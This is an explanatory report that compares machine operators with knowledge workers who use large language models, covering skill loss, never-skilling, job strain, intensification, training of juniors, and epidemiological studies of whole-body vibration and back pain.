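# Do Augmenting Tools Weaken or Strain Their Users? Evidence from Machine Operators and from Knowledge Workers Who Use Large Language Models

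## The question and the terms it needs

An augmenting technology is a tool that raises what a worker can produce while the worker stays in charge of the task. Excavators, chainsaws and forestry harvesters do this for physical work. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar for writing, analysis and programming. Occupational health specialists have studied machine operators for decades. Researchers began studying people who work with LLMs much more recently, but many also ask whether users keep the skills they had before the tool arrived and whether the work wears them out.

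An excavator operator who digs trenches for water pipes spends most of the shift in the cab. With a small movement of a lever, the operator can swing a bucket holding a tonne of soil, and by lunch has dug a trench that would take a crew with shovels several days. An analyst at an insurance company has an LLM write the first draft of most reports and nearly all the code for cleaning data, then corrects the output. Both get through far more work than they could alone. The skill questions are whether the operator can still judge a slope by eye if the excavator breaks down, and whether the analyst can still write the report or find an error in the code if the LLM goes offline. The health questions are how twenty years in the seat affect the operator's back, neck and nerves, and whether the analyst goes home more or less tired.

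### Augmentation and automation

Automation means that a machine or program does all or part of a task that a person used to do. The same tool can both augment and automate. An excavator augments its operator, who decides where the bucket goes at every moment, but it automated the digging that labourers once did with shovels. Some excavators also have automatic grade control. The operator enters a target depth, sensors track the bucket's position, and software keeps the bucket from cutting too deep. Operators used to need practice to hold the grade themselves. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of the task the person still does than to ask which kind of tool it is.

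The same goes for LLMs. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, review studies of AI at work. In their model of how a person uses such a system, the person sizes up the task, writes an input, judges the result, accepts, edits or regenerates it, and finishes the job. An analyst can do each step with care, or can paste in a request and forward the result without checking it. Delegation means giving an LLM a piece of cognitive work and taking its output, as opposed to asking it for hints or explanations.

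The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team once gave to a coworker or contractor. This is a narrower sense of delegation, since it counts only work that another person used to do. In most cases AI helped with part of a task. Workers kept 66% of the outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality. It doesn't measure attention either, because an analyst may leave a draft unchanged after checking every line or without reading it.

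### Skill loss, never-skilling and job deskilling

People use "deskilling" to describe both what happens to a worker and what happens to a job, so this report uses three narrower terms to keep the two apart.

Skill loss is a fall in a person's unaided performance at something they could once do. Crowston and Bolici cite a company whose accountants had relied on automated software for so long that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. The company found this out when it replaced the software with a less automated system.

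Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the work through which people learn it. A trainee who has only dug with automatic grade control may never learn to hold a grade by hand. The trainee has not lost a skill, so a researcher who looks only for falling test scores among experienced workers will miss the problem.

Job deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires, whatever happens to the worker's own skill. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment in which 50 non-programmers used an LLM to reproduce a web page, and 95% of them did so in about the same time as professional programmers. The LLM reduced how much a person needed to know to do the task, but the professionals had not lost any skill.

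Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" broadly. They apply it when a tool helps novices more than experts, because a worker then needs less skill to perform well. That is reasonable as a description of jobs, but it isn't evidence that anyone's own ability fell, and several of the studies they classify under "deskilling" measured only what people produced while using the tool. They also describe the opposite outcome, upskilling, at a paper mill where automation gave production workers control over more of the process and some of their managers' functions.

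Jobs can change a lot before anyone knows how the changes affect workers. *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 firms that use Claude, conducted by researchers at Anthropic, which makes it. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Reduced hiring could contribute to never-skilling if firms hire fewer beginners, who would then lose the chance to learn on the job, but this is an inference from the interviews, not a reported finding.

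### Performance and learning

Much of the argument about skill depends on a distinction that the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork set out in a 2015 review, *Learning Versus Performance*. Performance is what an observer can measure while someone is practising. Learning is a relatively lasting change in knowledge or behaviour, and it shows only later, when the person has to remember the material or use it somewhere new. A way of practising that improves one can worsen the other. In a 1979 experiment, John Shea and Robyn Morgan had people practise three patterns of quick arm movements. Those who drilled one pattern at a time were faster during practice, but those who practised the patterns in mixed order did better when tested ten days later.

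Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with a tool available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it with the tool removed. A tool can widen the gap between them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured assisted performance. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight with Opus 4.6. That is a large gain in output, but it does not show how much participants learned about the program, if anything.

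Output with the tool does not show how well people can work without it. Researchers have to take the tool away to measure that ability. A withdrawal study does this and compares people's performance afterwards with their own earlier level or with that of people who never had the tool.

### Terms for health

Two physical exposures come up constantly in research on machine operators. Whole-body vibration reaches a seated or standing operator through the seat or floor, as in an excavator cab. Hand-arm vibration reaches the hands and arms from a held tool such as a chainsaw. Researchers express a day's exposure as A(8), the steady level that would give the same dose over eight hours, in metres per second squared (m/s²). For a single source of vibration the formula is

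A(8) = a × √(T/8)

where a is the measured vibration and T the hours of exposure. Four hours at 0.7 m/s² comes to an A(8) of about 0.5. It doesn't come to half of 0.7, because the dose grows with the square of the vibration level.

There is no equivalent unit for what an analyst goes through in a day. Mental strain means fatigue, stress or exhaustion caused by the demands of work, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Work intensification means more tasks, a faster pace or longer hours for the same job. Because intensification describes the work rather than the strain on the worker, a busier day does not by itself prove harm.

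### Reading the numbers

A few statistics recur in this research, and one invented example illustrates most of them. Suppose that 30 of 100 excavator operators develop back pain in a year, compared with 20 of 100 office workers.

The relative risk is the first proportion divided by the second, 30% over 20%, or 1.5. An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds are the number of people with the condition divided by the number without it. Here the odds ratio is 30/70 divided by 20/80, or about 1.7. When a complaint is as common as back pain, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk, so readers who take an odds ratio of 1.7 to mean "70% more likely" will overestimate the increase in risk.

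A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the example, the interval around the relative risk of 1.5 runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.5. Because this range includes 1, which means no difference, the study doesn't establish whether operators are worse off. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 1.8.

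Researchers often compare test scores and scale ratings using a standardised difference, or Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups). If people who practised without an LLM average 70 points on a test, people who practised with one average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 69% of the higher-scoring group would score above the other group's average.

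### The healthy worker effect

These statistics are of little use if the comparison includes the wrong people. Working people tend to be healthier than the general population because illness keeps some people from getting jobs and forces others to leave them. This is called the healthy worker effect. Suppose 100 people start work as excavator operators and 30 of them develop serious back pain. If 15 of those 30 leave for other jobs, a survey of the remaining 85 operators will find 15 with back pain, or 18%, which makes the job look safer than it is. Comparing operators with other workers removes part of the problem, and following the same people over time, including those who quit, removes more of it.

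Surveys of AI users have a related problem with selection. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for the polling company Gallup that US employees who use AI are more likely to hold quality jobs already. If they are more content than non-users, the job may be the reason. Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Overworked people have good reason to try an LLM, and a survey would then find AI users more stressed even if the tool had brought them some relief.

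### How many people use AI at work

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, the figures were 10%, 23% and 45%, according to a survey of 23,068 employed adults reported in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use varied widely by industry. In August 2026 it was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in the other industries Gallup tracks.

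Other surveys give somewhat different totals because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of workers have used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, using a broad definition that includes voice recognition. The most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas, at 32% each. Workers with a bachelor's degree or more were much more likely to use AI to interpret, translate or summarise information (46%) than those with a high school diploma or less (16%).

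Hours of use matter more than the number of users for any effect that builds up with exposure. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, gives figures from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey series. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If users work average hours, that averages five to six hours per user in a 40-hour week. An excavator operator may spend that long in the cab in a single day. The typical LLM user has so far used these tools lightly and for a short time, so a lack of visible harm across the workforce would be weak evidence that the heaviest users are unharmed.

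### From chatbots to agents

LLM tools are changing while researchers study them. A chatbot answers one request at a time, and the user decides what to do with each answer. An AI agent is an LLM that works through many steps by itself, such as searching files, writing code, running it and fixing errors, before it reports back.

METR measure how far this has gone with a 50% time horizon, which their *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with their current tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant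 to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's tasks are mostly software work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for eight hours. Nor does it mean that the agent can take over a job. METR point out that their tasks are cleaner than most real work and need little of the background knowledge that an established employee has.

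People therefore still have to supervise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports on research by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, among 1,100 developers and technology professionals. Their use of agents at work had risen sharply within a year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do on their own, and 82% of respondents worried about agents' accuracy and security.

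Most studies of LLM users tested chatbots, often on tasks that take an hour or less. That matched how people worked at the time. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about six in ten employees who used AI relied on chatbots or virtual assistants. By contrast, an analyst who supervises an agent writes a brief, waits, and then reviews work that might have taken a person a day or more, without having made any of the small decisions in it. The analyst gets less practice at drafting and coding than a chatbot user does, and perhaps more at specifying and checking. Chatbot studies can't settle whether this improves or weakens the analyst's skills, or whether it reduces or adds to strain.

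## Why a tool that helps could weaken or strain its user

Most theories of how augmenting tools affect their users are older than LLMs. Psychologists and engineers developed them for control rooms, cockpits and factories. The theories describe several ways a helpful tool can make a worker less skilled or more tired. One tool can do this in several ways at once, and some of the theories predict different effects for an excavator operator than for an analyst using an LLM.

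### Disuse

Skills fade without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this to automated industrial plants in an influential paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long spell of watching automatic controls, an experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner, because the sense of how far and when to move a control has faded. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often.

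An excavator operator who always digs with automatic grade control should therefore get worse at holding a grade by hand, but not at swinging the boom around a power line, which the software leaves to the operator. An analyst who delegates first drafts should get worse at drafting. An analyst who also delegates data cleaning will probably forget the commands first, and later perhaps lose the habit of asking why a column has gaps.

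Losing skill through disuse could also make a tool hard to give up. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models workers who copy their more successful peers. Their skill rises towards 1 while they work alone and falls towards 0 while they use AI. A population of experts adopts AI only if using it earns more than expert work, which is worth 1. But once everyone relies on AI, its value has to fall below 0.32, in one of the model's settings, before independent work can spread again. This is because anyone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill and earns little until they have relearned it. The main version of the model assumes that users' skill doesn't affect the quality of AI-assisted work, which fits an analyst who forwards drafts unread better than one who corrects them.

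### Lost difficulty

A tool can also keep people from learning a skill by removing the effort that makes learning last. Robert Bjork calls conditions that slow practice but improve learning "desirable difficulties." Examples include the mixed order in Shea and Morgan's arm-movement experiment, spacing practice out over time, and trying to answer a question before seeing the answer. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so a beginner who spends all afternoon on an error message and gives up may have learned very little.

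*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that junior professionals develop judgement by struggling with methods, data and cases, and that they miss this training if AI does the work for them. Bainbridge had a similar worry that operators might learn less about the plant if a computer display presented information so well that they could take it in without thinking.

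A trainee with automatic grade control should therefore dig a good trench on the first day but be slow to learn to dig one without it. For LLM users, the predicted effect on learning depends on what they ask for. A junior analyst who asks for finished code avoids the difficulty, while one who writes the code and then asks for a hint still faces most of it.

Users might also learn from a tool's failures. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who share a task with AI, and assumes that those who stay engaged learn in proportion to the chance that the AI works multiplied by the chance that it fails. Learning then peaks when the AI fails half the time and stops when it never fails. If this is roughly right, people will learn less as a tool improves beyond working half the time.

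### Monitoring and rare emergencies

Bainbridge's main point was that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In an automated plant, the operator's remaining work is usually to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Operators also need time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has only been monitoring may have to act without that preparation.

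Watching is no easier. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge those decisions.

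Bainbridge also pointed out that the people monitoring automated plants at the time had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on operator training because they give operators the least practice. Among other remedies, she suggested that operators control the plant manually for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

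Excavator operators mostly avoid this problem because they move the levers every few seconds and so remain in control. Automatic grade control introduces a small version of it. If a sensor slips, the operator has to notice that the trench looks too deep even though the display shows the intended depth.

An analyst using a chatbot has an answer to read every few minutes, while one using an agent may have nothing to do for an hour and then a long piece of work to judge. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to analysts, because it comes from studies of people watching a live display for rare signals. Analysts can choose when to read a report, and LLMs still make mistakes fairly often. As the mistakes get rarer, though, the analyst's job becomes more like that of Bainbridge's operator.

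Checking a tool's output can also cancel out its help. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. An analyst who doesn't trust the LLM could do the same.

### Demands, control and pace

The sociologist Robert Karasek argued in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979) that whether a job strains people depends on the combination of its demands and their decision latitude. Demands are how much work there is, how fast it comes and whether its requirements conflict. Decision latitude is how much say workers have over how they do the work, and how much skill they get to use. Demands energise workers, and latitude lets them act on that energy. Without latitude, the energy may turn into strain.

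Karasek's theory sorts jobs into four kinds by their demands and latitude, and it covers skill as well as health. A job with high demands is high-strain if latitude is low and active if latitude is high. A job with low demands is passive if latitude is low and low-strain if latitude is high. Karasek expected people to develop new skills in active jobs, and he expected passive jobs to reduce people's problem-solving in general.

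Karasek tested his job demands-control model on national surveys of male workers in the United States and Sweden, and found that mental strain was associated with the combination of heavy demands and low decision latitude. Demands and latitude were only weakly correlated in the US data (0.11), so many workers had heavy demands without low latitude, or the reverse. Later studies have given inconsistent results, according to the 2010 review *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model*. Karasek deliberately left out physical stressors, so the model covers only part of what an excavator operator experiences.

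In this theory, a tool's effect depends on how the employer uses it. An operator who plans the order of digging has an active job. If the site office sends the design straight to the grade-control system and trucks are queuing for soil, the same operator faces more demands and has less control. The sociologist Harry Braverman argued that managers use machinery to take control away from workers, which would make that the usual outcome. An analyst who decides when to use the LLM keeps an active job, but one who must approve forty AI drafts a day may have a high-strain job, and one who must approve four may have a passive job.

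AI can also assign work to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research linking stress and health risks among ride-hailing and logistics workers to the software that manages them. The paper also raises the question of how many AI agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

Work intensification adds to the demands on the user. Suppose an analyst spends four hours on a report, three drafting it and one deciding what to say and checking it. An LLM cuts the drafting to 36 minutes, so a report now takes 1.6 hours. If the analyst still writes two reports a day, nearly five hours are free. If the manager raises the target to five, the day is as long as before, but it contains five hours of deciding and checking instead of two, and less drafting, which may have been the restful part.

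### What reaches the body

Whole-body vibration travels up the spine, and the back muscles have to steady the trunk. Years of hand-arm vibration can damage nerves and small blood vessels in the hands. Sitting keeps the back and hips in nearly the same position for hours.

Intensification can cancel a physical benefit as well as a mental one. Daily vibration exposure, A(8), depends on the vibration level and the hours of exposure, not on the amount of soil moved. If a better excavator vibrates as much as the old one but does eight hours' work in four, A(8) falls by about 30% when the operator then leaves the cab. It doesn't fall if the operator keeps digging for the other four hours.

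Using an LLM doesn't expose an analyst to vibration. It could increase the time an analyst spends sitting if it lengthens the day at the desk or replaces walks to a colleague's office, but analysts already worked sitting down before they used LLMs.

### How a tool could do the opposite

Tools also protect and teach. An excavator spares people from shovelling all day and from standing in a trench that might collapse, so a fair assessment compares the harm from its vibration with the harm from the work it replaced. An LLM removes much less danger from office work, but it removes drudgery. It can also explain why code failed or show an analyst a method they had never tried.

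A tool can also free attention for harder work. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth during emergencies with the aircraft, apparently because they no longer had to fly by hand. They planned in less depth in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot was presumably handling. In another study, manual control worked better for a single simple task, and the autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulation.

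Rousse and Scapini propose building AI into apprenticeships, with human mentors who make sure novices use it to develop judgement and not as a shortcut. Such apprenticeships take time, as does practising higher skills, and workers have no time for either if their employer fills every hour the tool saves with other work.

### A small model of skill

A simple equation shows how disuse, practice and teaching combine. The numbers are invented for illustration.

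K(next) = (1−d)K + p(1−a) + m·a

K is unaided skill and a is the share of work the person delegates. In each period the person forgets a fraction d of their skill, learns p from doing all the work, and would learn m from watching the tool do all of it. Skill stops changing when forgetting and learning balance, at

K = (p(1−a) + m·a)/d

With d = 0.1, p = 10 and m = 5, the skill of an analyst who delegates nothing settles at 100, and the skill of one who delegates 60% settles at 70. If analysts learned more from watching than from doing, with m = 12, the second analyst's skill would settle at 112. In this model, delegation lowers skill whenever m is smaller than p.

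Skill declines slowly. An analyst who starts at 100 and begins delegating 60% is at 97 after one period and about 80 after ten, so a short study would catch only a small part of the eventual loss. Never-skilling is even harder to see. A novice who starts from zero reaches about 65 after ten periods without the tool and 46 with it. Because the novice with the tool still improves in every period, the shortfall shows only in a comparison with the novice without it.

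The equation has a fixed rate of delegation, but people may delegate more as their skill declines. Suppose analysts delegate 20% of their work if their skill is 80 or higher, and 80% if it is lower. With the original numbers, an analyst who starts at 85 rises to 90, and one who starts at 75 falls to 60. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds this kind of split in a fuller model, and more capable AI widens the range of starting points that end in low skill. The equation also has a constant workload. An analyst who delegates 60% of reports but handles 2.5 times as many still writes the same number unaided as before, though probably with more strain.

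Other models mostly differ in what they assume about m. In Lambiotte's, people learn nothing while using AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes that they learn something, but far less than from working alone. Either assumption implies that delegation lowers skill, so these models are not evidence that it does. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives when the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain in productivity, which can happen even if the AI is fully reliable.

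*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows for both decline and improvement. It models two general abilities that support each other, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). In one version, AI weakens reasoning directly but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities end up lower. If the help is between 1 and about 1.9 times as large as the harm, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. Above that, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough to raise both.

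The result depends on the balance between harm and help, as in the small equation. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it from data, so their model can't predict which outcome will occur. The model also concerns something much broader than skill at a task. An analyst who has become worse at writing reports hasn't necessarily become worse at reasoning, and nothing in the small equation implies it.

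### Passing skill to the next generation

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down. Juniors learn it by working alongside them, often on routine tasks. Two economic models cover what happens when AI takes over those tasks.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, assumes that people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and that novices end up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. The best experts each train more than one successor, so their skill spreads and output grows. If machines take over more of the routine work, each expert needs fewer novices. Even if nobody loses a job, some novices then move to less skilled experts, learn less, and later become worse mentors.

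In Ide's illustrative example, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. By Ide's formula, output immediately rises by about 68%, but its growth slows from roughly 30% to 10% per period. By the third period, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new automation. The example's discount rate suggests periods of about ten years, so the reversal takes around three decades.

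Experts in the model don't prevent this because novices have no money and can't borrow against future earnings. Novices can pay for training only by accepting low wages, and wages can't go below zero, so the best experts give up training positions that are worth more to society than to the experts themselves. The harm shrinks or disappears if automation lets each expert run more projects and hire more novices in total, if technology creates new tasks for novices, or if the automated tasks taught novices nothing. Ide notes early signs that AI has reduced junior hiring, but the evidence doesn't yet show where the affected juniors go.

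*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) considers one senior and one junior. Firms hesitate to pay for general training because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. Juniors get around this problem by paying for their training with their work as they learn. *The AI Becker problem*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, the associate has less to offer in exchange for training, which is why Rayo says in Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing."

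AI also makes a fully trained associate more productive, which gives the firm a reason to keep training people. Garicano and Rayo compare what a trained associate produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if AI alone does work worth $100,000 a year, an associate must produce more than about $272,000 with its help to pass this threshold. Below the threshold, training can continue without that guarantee, but the training period shortens, and further advances in AI could make training collapse. The model assumes that juniors can neither pay for training in advance nor make a binding promise to pay later. Kim describes ways to relax this assumption, such as government loans or an agreement to work for lower pay after training.

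Machines may have similar effects on a building site. A labourer who checks the depth of a trench can watch a good operator at work. Automatic grade control makes much of that checking unnecessary, so the labourer may get fewer chances to watch. This is an inference from the theory, which both papers developed for professional work.

### Which mechanisms carry over to LLMs

| Mechanism | Does it apply to LLM users? | Main difference from machine work |
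|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Yes | It affects writing, analysis and coding more than control of a machine |
| Lost difficulty | Yes | The user can ask for a hint and not an answer |
| Monitoring | Partly | Errors are more common, and the user can often choose when to check |
| High demands, low control | Yes, depending on the employer | Physical stressors matter much less |
| Vibration | No | An LLM produces none |
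| Sitting | Partly | The desk job usually came before the LLM |
| Intensification | Yes | An analyst can take the work home |
| Loss of training tasks | Plausibly | One LLM can do junior work in many occupations |
| Removal of physical danger | Rarely | Most office work had little to remove |

The analogy also fails for skill loss, which is more worrying for the analyst. People who dig with excavators have presumably become worse at digging with shovels, but they don't need that skill to see that a trench is in the wrong place. An analyst who delegates coding can lose some of the understanding of code that is often needed to find mistakes in it.

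Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes what can happen without that skill. Consultants who used AI on a task it couldn't solve did about 19 percentage points worse, which Brookings attributes to their lacking the expertise to spot the AI's confident errors. Because the consultants had the tool throughout, the result shows the danger of relying on AI without enough expertise, but doesn't show that AI had reduced their expertise.

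## Studies comparing machine operators' backs and necks with other workers'

Back pain is so common that many excavator operators would have had it in any job, so an operator's back pain is weak evidence that the machine caused it. Epidemiologists therefore compare operators with other workers, or operators of rough machines with operators of smooth ones. They need a way to measure how rough a machine is, and they must choose the other workers carefully because that choice affects the result.

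### Measuring vibration at the seat

Most studies measure vibration using an international standard, ISO 2631-1. A technician lays a pad containing accelerometers on the seat, and the operator sits on it and works as usual. The pad records acceleration forwards and backwards, side to side, and up and down. Software gives more weight to the frequencies that affect the body most. It then squares the readings in each direction, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives the typical strength of the vibration in m/s². It then multiplies the two horizontal values by 1.4.

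Researchers differ in how they turn the three values into one. Some use the highest, as EU law does, and others use the vector sum, which is the square root of the sum of the three squares. If a bulldozer ride has values of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.50, the first method gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.78.

The result goes into the formula for A(8). Ten hours on a machine that vibrates at 0.6 m/s² gives an A(8) of 0.6 × √(10/8), or 0.67 m/s², and four hours gives 0.42 m/s².

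*Directive 2002/44/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2002) sets a daily action value of 0.5 m/s² and a daily limit value of 1.15 m/s². Above the action value, employers must run a programme to reduce exposure, for example with better seats, smoother machines or shorter hours, and operators have a right to health checks. Above the limit value, employers must reduce exposure immediately. An operator of the machine in the example would pass the action value after about five and a half hours but would need 29 hours to reach the limit value.

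A(8) can understate jolts, such as those from driving a loader over a rut. ISO 2631-1 therefore has a second measure, the vibration dose value (VDV), which uses the fourth power of acceleration instead of the square. A moment ten times as strong as the background counts 100 times as much in calculating A(8) and 10,000 times as much in calculating VDV. VDV may also predict health effects better. *Scientific basis and applicability of the ISO 2631–1 health guidance caution zone* (Tarabini, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year study of 537 professional drivers in which VDV predicted low back pain better than A(8) did.

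### Office staff or manual workers

The largest study, *Exposure to whole-body vibration and hospitalization due to lumbar disc herniation* (Wahlström, Burström and colleagues, 2018), followed 288,926 men in Sweden who had attended health examinations for construction workers between 1971 and 1992. A herniated disc is one whose soft centre has pushed out of place. It can press on a nerve and cause severe pain, numbness or weakness in the leg. The researchers estimated each man's exposure to vibration from his job title, using a survey of building sites from the mid-1970s, and then searched the national hospital register for men hospitalized with a herniated disc in the lower back between 1987 and 2010.

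| Group | Men | Cases in hospital | Relative risk (95% interval) | Relative risk at ages 30–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar staff and foremen | 38,475 | 293 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction workers with little or no vibration | 235,219 | 2,417 | 1.23 (1.08–1.39) | 1.47 (1.22–1.78) |
| Construction workers with moderate to high vibration | 15,232 | 170 | 1.35 (1.12–1.63) | 1.69 (1.29–2.21) |

Men exposed to vibration were 35% more likely than white-collar staff and foremen to be hospitalized with a herniated disc. Construction workers with hardly any exposure were 23% more likely. About two-thirds of the exposed men's extra risk was therefore also present in men who had little exposure, so the 35% figure is not clear evidence against the machines.

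Wahlström and colleagues also compared manual workers only with each other, adjusting for back load (heavy lifting and strained positions). The relative risk was 1.19, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.46, which is compatible with a modest effect of vibration and, just barely, with no effect.

The 1.35 is the relevant figure for someone choosing between a cab and an office. The comparison among manual workers is more useful for judging whether the cab is worse than the rest of the building site. It also comes closer to showing what an augmenting machine does to its user, since the alternative to an excavator is usually a shovel. Even the 1.19 doesn't quite show this, because it is adjusted for back load. The adjustment helps isolate the effect of vibration, but it leaves out one of the main benefits of a machine, which is sparing people from lifting.

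The extra risk was also small in absolute terms. Before adjustment, about 1.1% of the exposed men and 0.8% of the white-collar staff and foremen went into hospital with a herniated disc during the 24 years.

The study could have missed part of the effect. About six in seven of the exposed men had jobs with vibration that specialists at the time rated as acceptable or lower, so the study provides little evidence about the roughest machines. Some foremen had probably operated machines earlier in their careers, and some operators changed jobs after their first examination, which determined their exposure group. On the other hand, most people with a herniated disc never go into hospital for it. The researchers suggest that vibration may aggravate an existing hernia, in which case the relative risk would be lower for milder cases.

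### What happens when researchers pool the studies

*Whole-body vibration and the risk of low back pain and sciatica* (Burström, Nilsson and Wahlström, 2015) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 20 studies. It found odds ratios of 2.17 (1.61–2.91) for low back pain and 1.92 (1.38–2.67) for sciatica, pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve. Both are much higher than the Swedish figures.

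Part of the gap comes from using odds ratios for a common complaint. If 35% of unexposed workers have back pain, an odds ratio of 2.17 means about 54% of exposed workers have it, a relative risk of about 1.5. *A prospective cohort study of low-back outcomes and alternative measures* (Bovenzi and Schust, 2021) reports a similar difference from a 2010 European survey, in which 55% of drivers and mobile-plant operators had back pain, compared with 35% of teaching professionals. After adjustment for personal risk factors, the drivers and operators were 36% more likely to have it.

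The estimates also depend on the comparison group. Bovenzi and Schust note that the sciatica estimate came from nine cross-sectional studies, which measure exposure and pain at the same time, and that the unexposed groups included both manual and office workers. When Burström and colleagues compared workers exposed to high and low vibration, the estimate fell to 1.5 for both complaints. They also found signs of publication bias, especially for sciatica. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so a meta-analysis can overestimate the risk.

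Jahn, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational mechanical exposures as risk factor for chronic low-back pain*, used stricter criteria. They counted only pain that lasted more than three months, and they excluded studies that relied on job titles alone and cross-sectional studies, which can't show whether the exposure came before the pain. Seven studies of vibration gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.4 (1.1–1.7), and the four cohort studies among them, which followed workers over time, gave 1.3. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

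For comparison with vibration, the review's odds ratios were 1.7 for lifting and carrying, 1.5 for awkward postures and 1.2 for sitting, though the interval for sitting started at 1.0. If these estimates are roughly right, an operator who gives up heavy lifting for a vibrating seat is not clearly worse off. But 24 of the 26 studies relied on workers' own accounts of what they did, and people are poor at estimating how much they lift or how much their seat shakes.

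### Comparing operators with each other

Another way to avoid the problem of choosing outsiders is to compare drivers only with one another. Bovenzi and Schust used data on 537 Italian men who drove quarry machines, forklifts, cranes, garbage trucks and buses. The researchers measured vibration on a sample of the vehicles, combined the measurements with each man's years of driving to estimate his lifetime dose, and surveyed the men for up to two years. They used the dose at one survey to predict pain at the next, so they knew which came first.

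The odds of sciatic pain were 2.3 times as high (1.34–3.94) in the quarter of drivers with the highest lifetime dose as in the quarter with the lowest, after adjustment for age, body mass, physical workload and psychosocial factors at work. But drivers in the second-lowest quarter had no more pain than those in the lowest. Because the dose includes driving time, drivers with a high dose have usually also spent many years sitting in a cab, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the dose from the effect of sitting.

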